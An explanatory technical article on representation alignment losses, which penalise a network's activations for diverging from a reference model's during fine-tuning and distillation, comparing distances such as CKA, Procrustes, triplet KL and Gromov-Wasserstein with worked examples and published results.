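# Representation alignment losses: penalising mismatch with a reference model during fine-tuning

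## What is a penalty on representational mismatch?

A representation alignment loss is a penalty that researchers add to a neural network's training objective to keep the network's internal activity close to that of a second network. The penalty is small when the two networks respond to the same inputs in similar ways, and it grows as their responses diverge. Training lowers the sum of this penalty and the ordinary task error, so the network learns the task while its internal activity stays near, or moves toward, that of the second network. Engineers use such penalties to limit forgetting, to pass knowledge from one model to another and to speed up the training of image generators. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use related methods to make networks more like people or brains. "Alignment" here means similarity of representations, not the AI safety sense, which concerns a model's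 values and conduct.

### Representations and fine-tuning

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. These output numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector that is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, produce one such vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) or, for images, each small patch.

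A single activation vector is hard to interpret on its own, but its position relative to the vectors for other inputs is more informative. If a layer processes two images in much the same way, their vectors lie close together. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* ran 1,000 test images through image classifiers and recorded the distance between every pair of activation vectors. The resulting 1,000 × 1,000 table shows how the members of each category cluster and which categories lie near one another. This pattern is called the embedding geometry. The Gram matrix is a similar table that holds the inner product of each pair of vectors instead of the distance. Rotating all the vectors together changes the individual activations but leaves both tables unchanged.

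Fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on a large body of data and training it further on a narrower task. The usual objective contains only the task loss, so it does not penalise damage to representations that the new task does not need. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on images and text and fine-tuned it to control a robot arm. In one run of ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost 94% of its accuracy on questions about images within 10,000 steps. In another, a robot trained to pick up a green mug still picked up the green one in 90% of trials when the instruction named a pink one.

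### The general objective

The network in training is the student, and the network that supplies the target is the reference model (a "teacher" in much of the literature). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, a study of robot policies, write the objective in a form general enough to cover most of the methods in use:

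$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\sum_{(\ell,m)\in\mathcal{P}} w_{\ell m}\,\mathcal{A}\big(\phi_S(H^{\ell}),\,\phi_T(T^{m})\big)$$

Here $H^{\ell}$ is the student's activations at layer $\ell$, and $T^{m}$ is the reference's activations at layer $m$ on the same input. The readouts $\phi_S$ and $\phi_T$ extract what the penalty compares from each network. $\mathcal{A}$ measures the mismatch, the weights $w_{\ell m}$ set the importance of each pair of layers, and the penalty weight $\lambda(t)$ sets how much the total counts relative to the task loss at training step $t$. At each step, the same batch passes through both networks, and the gradient updates only the student. The reference usually stays frozen.

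Each symbol in the formula involves a choice, starting with which layers to match. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. They found that preserving only the last layer did little to prevent forgetting, so they matched activations from several depths. Dalal and colleagues match every layer of the language model inside their robot policy. Many robot and image-generation methods match a single middle layer.

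Readouts matter most when the two networks differ in size. If they share an architecture, the penalty can compare activations number by number. Otherwise the student needs a projector, a small trainable map from its own representation space to that of the reference. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) gives the form now common in image generation, in which a projector maps the student's features for each patch and the penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between the projected features and those of a frozen image encoder, averaged over patches. With a projector, the student doesn't have to reproduce the reference's activations, only hold information from which a small map can reconstruct them. The projector has no use after training, and *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (2026) discards it. Other readouts compare relations instead of features, such as attention maps (which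 parts of an image a layer relates to which others) or tables of pairwise distances.

The distance $\mathcal{A}$ is most often a squared error or a cosine, though many others exist, and each is blind to something different.

The simplest schedule keeps the penalty weight λ constant. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain, Align*, set λ to 10 throughout, whereas Zhang and colleagues use 0.1 in one of their experiments. The two values are a poor guide to which penalty is stronger, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the distance and of the task loss. Other researchers remove the penalty partway through training. The method in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* tracks the remaining mismatch and phases out the penalty once the mismatch stops falling. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, this happened at step 104,000, and the penalty reached zero by step 154,000.

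The two networks can also receive different inputs, although the formula assumes they receive the same one. Peng and colleagues convert a language model that writes from left to right into one that fills in masked words in any order. Their reference receives the intact text and the student receives a version with words missing, so the student has to produce representations from partial text that are similar to those the reference produces from the full text. In one training stage of *Align the Pair, Not the Sample*, the student starts from random noise that has no corresponding real image, so the researchers had to construct a target. Their candidates included the features of a random real image of the same class and the features of the generated image itself.

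### Early forms of the idea

The penalty grew out of model compression. Researchers had already trained small networks to imitate the outputs of large ones, a technique known as knowledge distillation. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) extended the imitation to hidden layers, to help train students that were deeper and thinner than their teachers and hard to train directly. First, the lower half of the student learned to predict the activations of the teacher's middle layer through a small trained regressor, an early projector. Then the whole student learned from the labels and the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, against 90.18% for a teacher with about 9 million. Romero and colleagues also warned that matching at a deeper student layer leaves the student less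 flexibility and increases the risk of constraining it too much.

In FitNets, the student first learns to match the teacher's activations and then learns the task. McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016), in *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, trained the student on both at once and matched distances between images instead of activations. For each batch, they computed the distances between pairs of images in the student and in the teacher, and penalised the squared difference between the two sets of distances. They lowered the penalty's weight linearly over training so that the task dominated by the end.

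McClure and Kriegeskorte's motive was partly neuroscientific. A network could learn to predict brain recordings directly through a linear map, but the map needs one parameter for every combination of network unit and recorded response, and brain data are scarce and expensive. Distance tables over the same images are the same size whatever produced them, so they can be compared without a map. McClure and Kriegeskorte tested the method with an artificial network as the teacher and left brain data for later work. The teacher was trained on CIFAR-10 and the student on CIFAR-100. The student's error was 28.77%, compared with 30.68% for a network without a teacher and 29.37% for one trained with FitNets-style hints. The improvement over hints was of borderline significance (p = 0.05). Copying the teacher's weights and fine-tuning them gave a much higher error, 38.75%.

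### Kinds of reference, and two aims

McClure and Kriegeskorte considered using either another network or a brain as the reference. Using another network is still common. In image generation and robotics, the reference is typically a frozen vision encoder that other researchers trained for other purposes.

Building a reference from human or brain data is harder because people's representations cannot be read off directly as activation vectors. Cognitive scientists often collect judgements of how similar two things are and place the items in a space where similar ones lie close together. Neuroscientists use recordings such as brain scans. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys work across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and distinguishes three aims: measuring the alignment of two systems, bringing their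 representations into a shared space, and increasing their alignment by changing at least one of them. An alignment penalty serves the third aim, but it also requires a way to measure alignment.

A third kind of reference, an earlier copy of the student, has become important as fine-tuning has spread. Mukhoti, Dalal, Peng and their colleagues all use one. This reference needs no projector because it has the same shape as the student.

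Researchers tend to choose a reference that suits their aim. They use an earlier copy of the student to preserve what it already has, and an outside model or a brain to add what it lacks. Peng and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, describing their method as preserving representations while the generation mechanism changes, rather than bringing in features from another model. But an outside model can also help with preservation. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot method, BlindVLA, that ties the student to an outside vision encoder to stop its visual representations from decaying.

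The penalty affects training differently under the two aims. When student and reference start as identical copies and read the same input, the penalty and its gradient are zero at the first step, and the penalty acts only as the student drifts. A very large λ would then hold the student where it began. When the reference is a different model, the mismatch is large from the start, and the penalty pulls the student's representations toward the reference's. This helps only if the reference's representations are useful to the student, which was often not the case when Zhang and colleagues tested this on robot policies.

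### Penalising weights or outputs instead

Researchers who want to preserve a model have two other obvious places to apply a penalty. Writing $\theta$ for the student's weights and $\theta_0$ for its starting weights, the options are:

| What the penalty compares | Added term |
|---|---|
| Weights | $\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ |
| Output probabilities | $\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$ |
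| Representations | $\lambda\,\lVert x_\theta-x_{\theta_0}\rVert^2$ |

In the last row, $x$ is the vector of activations at the chosen layers. The first term is called L2-SP, and *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) recommended it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign. For a language model, both distributions are over the next token.

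A weight penalty does not depend on the data. As Mukhoti and colleagues point out, two sets of weights can be far apart and still give similar outputs, so the penalty blocks harmless changes. It also allows small weight changes that have large effects on the outputs. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues more specifically that new facts mostly disturb old facts whose internal representations overlap with theirs. On this account, a limit on the size of the weight change protects all stored facts equally, regardless of overlap, while a KL penalty acts directly on the outputs where the interference appears.

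An experiment in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) also suggests this. The researchers taught a model a new image style under several objectives. L2-SP reduced the weight change to 0.60%. With the KL penalty, the weights changed by 1.57%, about as much as with no penalty, and the model learned the style best. The researchers suggest that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size, though they ran each objective only once.

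A KL penalty, for its part, leaves the hidden layers free. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show how much freedom that is in networks with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a weighted sum over its hidden neurons, and its Gram matrix is also a sum with one term per neuron:

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+b_j),\qquad H^{\top}H=\sum_j v_j v_j^{\top}$$

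where $v_j$ lists neuron $j$'s activity across all inputs. Now add a neuron whose outgoing weight $a_j$ is zero. The output does not change for any input, but the Gram matrix gains a new term. With spare neurons, Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function and have nearly uncorrelated geometries. This proves that the freedom exists, not that fine-tuning makes use of it.

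KL penalties also require the student and reference to have the same set of possible outputs, which rules out cases like the move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. They resist every change in behaviour, including the intended one. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that a KL penalty hampered learning on an artificial arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's.

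A representation penalty lets the weights change as long as the activations stay close to the reference model's, and it does not directly constrain the layers after the last one it matches. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the weights moved further under their feature penalty than under L2-SP, yet the features stayed closest to the original, even on image datasets not used in fine-tuning. Because the later layers are not directly constrained, the fine-tuned model can produce different outputs from the same representations. Matching the reference's geometry therefore does not guarantee matching its behaviour, and Theiss and colleagues found networks with highly correlated geometries that compute different functions.

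The evidence suggests that, of the three quantities, change in outputs best tracks forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on a digit task alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They then fitted a curve from each measure to forgetting. KL divergence from the original model's outputs, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 52% to 55% for changes in activations and 34% to 58% for changes in weights. The KL figure fell to 71% in large language models, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting.

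These results are evidence against the view that any change in the representations is damage. They do not settle whether penalising that change helps, since it may predict forgetting poorly across training methods and still be worth limiting within one method. When Mukhoti and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP, however, the methods that changed features the most also produced the most forgetting. The choice of distance may also matter. Shenfeld and colleagues measured activation change coordinate by coordinate, which counts a pure rotation of the representations as a large change even though a rotation preserves the embedding geometry.

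## Which distances can the penalty use, and what does each one ignore?

Every distance ignores some changes to the representations, called its invariances, and penalises the rest. Several distances ignore a pure rotation, unlike the coordinate-by-coordinate measure that Shenfeld and colleagues used. The student can alter its representations in any way the distance ignores without increasing the penalty, so choosing a distance means deciding which alterations are harmless.

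*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about three dozen measures, lists the changes to a representation that matter most in practice. These are reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting all the activation vectors together, multiplying them all by one factor, shifting them all by one vector, and applying any invertible linear map. Rotations preserve both the distances and the angles between the inputs' activation vectors, multiplying by a common factor preserves only the angles, and a general linear map preserves neither.

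Researchers disagree about which transformations a distance should ignore. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear map, because the next linear layer could undo it without changing the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is not invariant to such maps, and that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, a measure that ignores them cannot distinguish between full-rank representations.

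### Three points and two students

Suppose, for example, that the reference model represents three inputs as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Student A rotates these points by 90 degrees to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1), which preserves the size and shape of the triangle they form. Student B doubles the first coordinate, giving (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1), which stretches the triangle. Each set of points averages to zero, which simplifies the arithmetic.

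| Distance from the reference | Changes it ignores | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pointwise error | none | 8 | 2 |
| Mean cosine distance | length of each vector | 1 | 0.017 |
| Squared error after the best linear map | any invertible linear map | 0 | 0 |
| Gram distance | rotation, reflection | 0 | 6 |
| 1 − CKA | rotation, reflection, common factor, shift | 0 | 0.093 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | rotation, reflection | 0 | 1.83 |
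| KL loss on a triplet | rotation, reflection, a constant added to every similarity | 0 | 0.41 |
| Share of nearest neighbours lost | anything that keeps the neighbour sets | 0 | 0 or 0.33 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein distance | rotation, reflection, shift, reordering of the inputs | 0 | 1.02 |

The rows have different units, so the table supports comparisons between A and B within a row but not between rows.

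### Comparing activations point by point

Write $r_i$ for the reference's activation vector on input $i$ and $s_i$ for the student's, and stack them as the rows of two matrices $R$ and $S$. The simplest penalty is the squared pointwise error:

$$\sum_i \lVert s_i - r_i\rVert^2$$

The three inputs contribute 2, 2 and 4 to A's penalty, for a total of 8, and 1, 0 and 1 to B's, for a total of 2. A's penalty is four times B's, even though A has the correct geometry and B's is distorted.

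Whether pointwise error should penalise a rotation depends on what comes after the matched layer. If the later layers are frozen, they can't adapt to the rotated input, so a high penalty is appropriate. If they train along with the rest of the student, they can learn to compensate for the rotation, and the penalty discourages a harmless change. Pointwise error suits a student that starts as a copy of the reference, because each coordinate then has the same role in both networks. Separately trained networks have no such correspondence between their neurons.

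Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between $s_i$ and $r_i$, so it ignores their lengths. Each of A's vectors is perpendicular to its counterpart in the reference, so A's average distance is 1. Two of B's vectors, including the one stretched from (1, 0) to (2, 0), point in the same direction as their counterparts and have a distance of 0. The third has a cosine of $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.949$, which gives B an average of 0.017.

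A projector changes the comparison more radically. If the projector is linear and fits as well as it can, the penalty becomes

$$\min_P \lVert SP - R\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For A, the best $P$ turns the points back by 90 degrees. For B, it halves the first coordinate. Both errors are 0, so this penalty cannot distinguish a faithful triangle from a stretched one. It also works in one direction only. The student may carry any amount of further information that the projector discards.

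### Gram matrices and CKA

A penalty on relations among inputs needs no projector. The reference's Gram matrix, its table of inner products, is $K_R = RR^\top$, the student's is $K_S = SS^\top$, and the Gram distance is $\lVert K_S - K_R\rVert_F$. In the example,

$$K_R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&-4\\0&1&-1\\-4&-1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Student A is a pure rotation, so its matrix equals $K_R$ and its distance is 0. Student B's matrix differs from $K_R$ in four entries, each by 3, so its distance is $\sqrt{4\times 9}=6$. These entries involve only the first and third inputs, the two that the stretch moved.

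The Gram distance is sensitive to overall scale. A student that doubled every coordinate would keep the shape of the triangle exactly, yet its distance would be about 9.5, worse than B's. Saha, Bialkowski and Khalifa (2022), in *Distilling Representational Similarity using Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA)*, objected to this property in the distillation losses of the time. One of those losses, similarity-preserving distillation, takes the squared difference of two Gram matrices after normalising their rows. In their view it penalises a student for failing to copy the teacher's scale, although a network's ability to separate classes depends on the shape of the distribution. They proposed using centred kernel alignment as the loss instead:

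$$1-\mathrm{CKA},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle \tilde K_R,\tilde K_S\rangle}{\lVert\tilde K_R\rVert_F\,\lVert\tilde K_S\rVert_F},\qquad \tilde K=HKH,\quad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the products, and $H$ subtracts the mean activation vector. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector. It ignores any common scaling of the activations because it divides by the norms, and any constant shift because the matrices are centred.

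Saha and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, with larger ResNets as teachers. They computed the loss on batches of 128 images and gave it the same weight as the classification loss. They report that, in runs with a single random seed, CKA beat similarity-preserving distillation and two other relational losses on three image datasets. Researchers still use the loss in this form. For example, *TORA* (2026), a method for assembling three-dimensional shapes from parts, applies it to a random sample of the tokens inside the network, so the "inputs" in the formula are parts of a single scene.

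For B, the inner product of the two Gram matrices is 25 and their squared norms are 10 and 76, so CKA is $25/\sqrt{760}\approx 0.907$. This is high given that the student has doubled one of its two axes. Stretching that axis further changes little. Even if the factor grows without limit, so that the three points approach a straight line (relative to their spread), CKA never falls below 0.79. A penalty of $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ therefore becomes small long before the two shapes agree.

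### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance first rotates or reflects the student's points to fit the reference's as closely as possible, and then measures the error that remains:

$$d_P^2=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert SQ-R\rVert_F^2=\lVert S\rVert_F^2+\lVert R\rVert_F^2-2\lVert R^\top S\rVert_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions). It comes from expanding the square. Rotation does not change the lengths of the student's vectors, so only the term $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top S^\top R)$ depends on $Q$, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace's maximum over all rotations and reflections is the sum of the singular values of $S^\top R$. The formula on the right can therefore be computed without finding $Q$, and it also works when the two networks have different widths.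 Training on it requires differentiating through the singular values, which is a separate difficulty.

For A the squared lengths add up to 4 in each network and the nuclear norm is also 4, so the distance is $4+4-8=0$. For B,

$$R^\top S=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lVert R^\top S\rVert_*=\sqrt{37}\approx 6.08,\qquad d_P^2=10+4-2\sqrt{37}\approx 1.83$$

The best rotation, about 9.5 degrees, lowers B's squared error only from 2 to 1.83. Almost all of B's pointwise error is distortion that no rotation can remove, whereas all of A's came from the choice of axes.

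The same singular values, about 4.84 and 1.24, explain why CKA penalises B only lightly. The Procrustes formula adds them, and the larger one makes up 80% of the total. The numerator of CKA adds their squares ($23.5+1.5=25$), which raises the larger one's share to 94%. Squaring therefore makes CKA depend mostly on the directions in which both networks vary most. A direction with little variance can disappear with little effect on the score, even if the task depends on it.

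Procrustes distance does not ignore differences in overall scale. A student with every coordinate doubled would have a squared distance of 4, larger than B's. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) centres both sets of points before the Procrustes comparison, so the comparison also ignores shifts. Without centring, a shift counts as an error.

### Similarities within triplets

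When the reference comes from human judgements, the data often concern three items at a time: a participant sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, built a loss on this unit. Their reference is a vision model that they had first adjusted to match human choices. For each triplet $(i,j,k)$ they take the three pairwise inner products and turn them into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total:

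$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[K^R_{ij},K^R_{ik},K^R_{jk}]}{\tau_R}\right),\quad q=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[K^S_{ij},K^S_{ik},K^S_{jk}]}{\tau_S}\right),\quad \mathcal A=\frac1B\sum_{\text{triplets}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$B$ is the number of triplets in the batch. The temperatures $\tau_R$ and $\tau_S$ control how sharply the probabilities favour the most similar pair, and Muttenthaler and colleagues chose them by search.

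The three points of the example form one triplet. With both temperatures at 1, the reference's similarities (0, −1, −1) become probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Student A has the same similarities, so its loss is 0. Student B's similarities (0, −4, −1) become 0.72, 0.01 and 0.27, and its loss is 0.41. Both B and the reference make the third point the odd one out, so a loss that compared only this choice would not penalise B. The KL loss also requires the student to match the reference's probabilities for the other two pairs.

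Adding the same constant to all of a softmax's inputs does not change its output. If every triplet has zero loss, the student's similarities therefore equal the reference's multiplied by a factor set by the temperatures, plus a constant. This constant is the same for the whole set because overlapping triplets share pairs. The loss never uses the inner product of a vector with itself, so it constrains the vectors' lengths only indirectly.

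### Nearest neighbours

Neighbourhood overlap discards even more. For each input, find the $k$ nearest other inputs in each network, and call these sets $N_R(i)$ and $N_S(i)$. The overlap is the average share of common neighbours:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_R(i)\cap N_S(i)|}{k}$$

With $k=1$, the first two points are each other's nearest neighbours in the reference and in both students. The third point is equally far from the other two in the reference but closer to the second in B, so B's overlap is 1 or 2/3, depending on how the program breaks the tie. With $k=2$, the overlap is 1 for any student, since each point has only two others to choose from. Gröger and colleagues prove that unrelated representations have an expected overlap of $k/(n-1)$, so a score means little without $k$ and $n$. The overlap also changes in jumps, when the sets of nearest neighbours change, so ordinary gradient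 descent can't optimise it.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases where neighbour overlap misses large changes inside and outside a neighbourhood. In the first, two clusters of $k$ points each lie very far apart, and the points within one cluster are shuffled. Each point's $k-1$ nearest neighbours are still the rest of its own cluster, so the overlap stays at 1 although the positions inside the shuffled cluster no longer correspond. CKA also approaches 1, because the gap between the clusters dominates every large entry of the Gram matrix. In the second case, the third of three tight clusters moves from beside the first to beside the second. Each cluster stays intact, so the overlap is again 1 although the overall layout has changed.

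Soares and colleagues instead propose the Triplet Similarity Index, the share of comparisons of the form "input a is closer to b than to c" on which two representations agree. Student B scores 2/3, because it breaks the tie at the third point. Unrelated representations score about one half, regardless of their width or the number of inputs. The index also limits the influence of outliers. When they moved 2% of a set of points far away, CKA and neighbourhood overlap fell almost to zero as the displacement grew, while the index stayed near 0.94. A penalty built on CKA could likewise respond mostly to a few extreme activations.

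The triplet index ignores changes in distance that leave each point's nearest-to-farthest ordering of the other points the same. For example, if four points on a line form two close pairs with a wide gap between them, shrinking the distance within the second pair from 2 to 1 preserves these orderings, and the index stays at 1. A version that compares the distance within one pair of points to the distance within a separate pair drops to 1/3.

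Local and global measures can disagree on real models too. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared image and text models on data in which one caption could match several images. As the number of valid matches grew, neighbourhood overlap fell while CKA stayed flat. Gröger and colleagues compared vision and language models of increasing size. After they corrected each measure for the similarity that arises by chance, most of the apparent convergence in CKA disappeared. The models still matched on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours. These models were not trained to match, so the finding does not show which penalty works best. It does suggest that a penalty on exact distances enforces a similarity that good networks do not have by default, and that a penalty on neighbourhoods is less strict.

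### Matching without known pairs

All the distances so far need to know which student vector belongs with which reference vector. During fine-tuning this is automatic, because both networks process the same inputs. It is not automatic when the reference comes from brain recordings or from a model trained on other data. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance finds the correspondence as part of the calculation. It compares the table of distances within the reference, $D^R$, with the table within the student, $D^S$:

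$$\min_{T}\ \sum_{i,j,k,l}\bigl|D^R_{ik}-D^S_{jl}\bigr|^2\,T_{ij}T_{kl}$$

$T_{ij}$ is how much of reference point $i$'s weight the matching assigns to student point $j$. With equally weighted points, every row and column of $T$ sums to $1/n$. A good matching sends pairs of close points to pairs of close points. Some versions include a factor of one half.

The reference triangle has sides of length 1.41, 2.24 and 2.24, and student B's has sides of length 2.24, 4.12 and 2.83. The best match pairs the shortest side of one triangle with the shortest side of the other. The squared differences are then about 0.68, 3.56 and 0.35. Each is counted twice with a weight of 1/9, which gives a total of 1.02. Student A's triangle has the same side lengths as the reference, so its distance is 0.

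The freedom to rematch is also a weakness when the correct pairs are known, because the penalty can miss swapped vectors. If a student has exactly the reference's three points, but with the vectors of the first and third inputs exchanged, its Gram distance is about 2.45 while its Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 0.

Even a perfect score may not identify the right matching. In the example, exchanging the reference's first two points leaves all its distances unchanged, because the triangle is symmetric about the line between them. Two matchings between A and the reference therefore score 0, but only one is correct. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the correct matching is the unique optimum exactly when the data distribution has no symmetry. Almost any small irregularity is enough to break a symmetry.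 Their theorem also requires a distance that both models share. Euclidean distance between activations is usually not shared, because two models of the same data can stretch their spaces differently, so Syrota and colleagues instead measure the length of paths along the surface on which the data lie. Some common training objectives spread representations evenly over a sphere, which creates the symmetry that prevents a unique match.

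Training losses have used the distance despite this. In *Learning Generative Models across Incomparable Spaces*, Bunne, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2019) trained generators whose output had a different dimension or type from the data. They found that the loss fixed the relations among samples but not other properties, including position, so they added a term to keep the samples centred on the origin. *Gromov-Wasserstein Distillation for Inductive Multi-View Embedding* (2026) trains a neural student to minimise the distance directly, as a baseline for its own method. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses the distance to bring a model's similarity structure closer to that of brain data.

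### What a loss of zero guarantees

In the example, B can reach zero under one distance but not under another. Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) prove three theorems about this difference in *Knowledge Distillation through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*. They scale every activation vector to length 1, so that inner products are cosines of angles, and call the geometry perfectly preserved when the two Gram matrices are equal.

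The theorem on projectors covers the case where a linear map $P$ fits perfectly, so that $SP=R$ and the reference's Gram matrix is $SPP^\top S^\top$. This equals the student's Gram matrix, $SS^\top$, if $PP^\top$ is the identity, meaning that $P$ only rotates or reflects the student's space. When the student's vectors span their whole space, the two matrices are equal only for such $P$. An unrestricted projector can therefore reach zero error while the angles differ, as it does for B, where $P$ halves one axis. Restricting $P$ to rotations and reflections makes the projector loss similar to the Procrustes distance.

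The Procrustes distance is zero exactly when the Gram distance is zero. A rotation can carry the student's points exactly onto the reference's if and only if the inner products among the student's points equal those among the reference's.

The theorem on CKA needs more care. Start from a student and a reference with the same Gram matrix $K$, with the points centred and of length 1. Let $J$ be the matrix of all ones, and for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 replace the reference's matrix with

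$$K'=(1-\varepsilon)K+\varepsilon J$$

Each cosine moves toward 1, so the new reference points all lie closer together in angle. The Gram distance follows directly:

$$\lVert K'-K\rVert_F=\lVert\varepsilon(J-K)\rVert_F=\varepsilon\,\lVert K-J\rVert_F$$

Bhattarai and colleagues state $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but the correct value is $\varepsilon$, as in this calculation, because a constant factor comes out of a norm unchanged. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the published formula makes the distance ten times too large.

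The paper pairs this with the claim that $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Its formula for CKA omits the matrix $H$, on the grounds that the original points are already centred. Their centring makes $\langle K,J\rangle$ zero, and with $\lVert J\rVert_F=n$ the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\lVert K\rVert_F}{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2\lVert K\rVert_F^2+\varepsilon^2n^2}}$$

The published proof uses a lower bound on $\lVert K'\rVert_F$ where it needs an upper bound, and the claim does not hold in general. It holds when $\varepsilon$ is at most $2/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions the points span. For points spread evenly over 100 dimensions, $\varepsilon=0.2$ gives $1-\mathrm{CKA}\approx 0.63$.

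With the centring step included, CKA equals exactly 1 for every $\varepsilon$ below 1. The new points are the old ones shrunk by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, with one extra coordinate equal to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for every input, so only the scale and position have changed. Centring turns $J$ into zero and leaves $(1-\varepsilon)K$. For example, if the original points form two groups at opposite ends of a line, the groups are perpendicular as seen from the origin at $\varepsilon=0.5$, but CKA is still 1.

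So the theorem's conclusion holds, although two steps of its proof do not. It is less clear how much this conclusion matters. When centred CKA is exactly 1, the student's points have the same shape as the reference's up to rotation, scale and shift, so the relative distances among inputs are preserved. Only angles measured from the origin can differ, and a later layer with a trainable bias can undo a shift. CKA's more practical weakness is that it can stay high when the shape changes, as it does for student B, which still scores 0.907.

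All three theorems assume a loss of exactly zero, which training rarely reaches. A student narrower than its teacher may be unable to reach it, because equal Gram matrices require the teacher's vectors to span no more dimensions than the student has.

### Tests on synthetic vectors and language models

Bhattarai and colleagues first tested the distances on artificial data. They generated 22,026 teacher vectors in 1,000 dimensions, all nearly perpendicular to one another (no cosine above 0.2 in absolute value). The student vectors had 500 dimensions and started as random projections of the teacher vectors. The researchers adjusted the student vectors directly by gradient descent, in batches of 256, under each of four losses, then estimated how many were nearly perpendicular to all the others in the group.

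Procrustes and Gram distance produced the largest groups of nearly perpendicular vectors. Procrustes was steadier, and the researchers attribute the fluctuations under the Gram loss to noise between batches. Under the CKA loss, the number of nearly perpendicular vectors fell substantially even as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ approached zero. The linear projector gave noisy and poor results. These results support the theory in a setting where zero loss over the full set is impossible. However, the test favours Gram and Procrustes distance because it counts small inner products, and those losses match inner products.

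It matters more whether preserving the teacher's geometry makes a better student. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, on three tasks and distilled it into a smaller BERT. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). The researchers chose them from a suite of nine because they showed the widest gap between teacher and student. The table gives results for a penalty on one middle layer. "Outputs" means a KL loss on the teacher's predictions, and MRPC has two scores, accuracy and F1, which balances missed positives against false positives.

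| What the student learned from | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 51.02 | 61.73 | 81.6 / 87.7 |
| Labels, outputs | 51.52 | 63.89 | 81.3 / 86.6 |
| Labels, outputs, CKA | 52.04 | 64.62 | 81.3 / 84.6 |
| Labels, outputs, Procrustes | 54.97 | 65.70 | 83.5 / 88.7 |
| Outputs, CKA | 52.03 | 64.62 | 81.1 / 87.3 |
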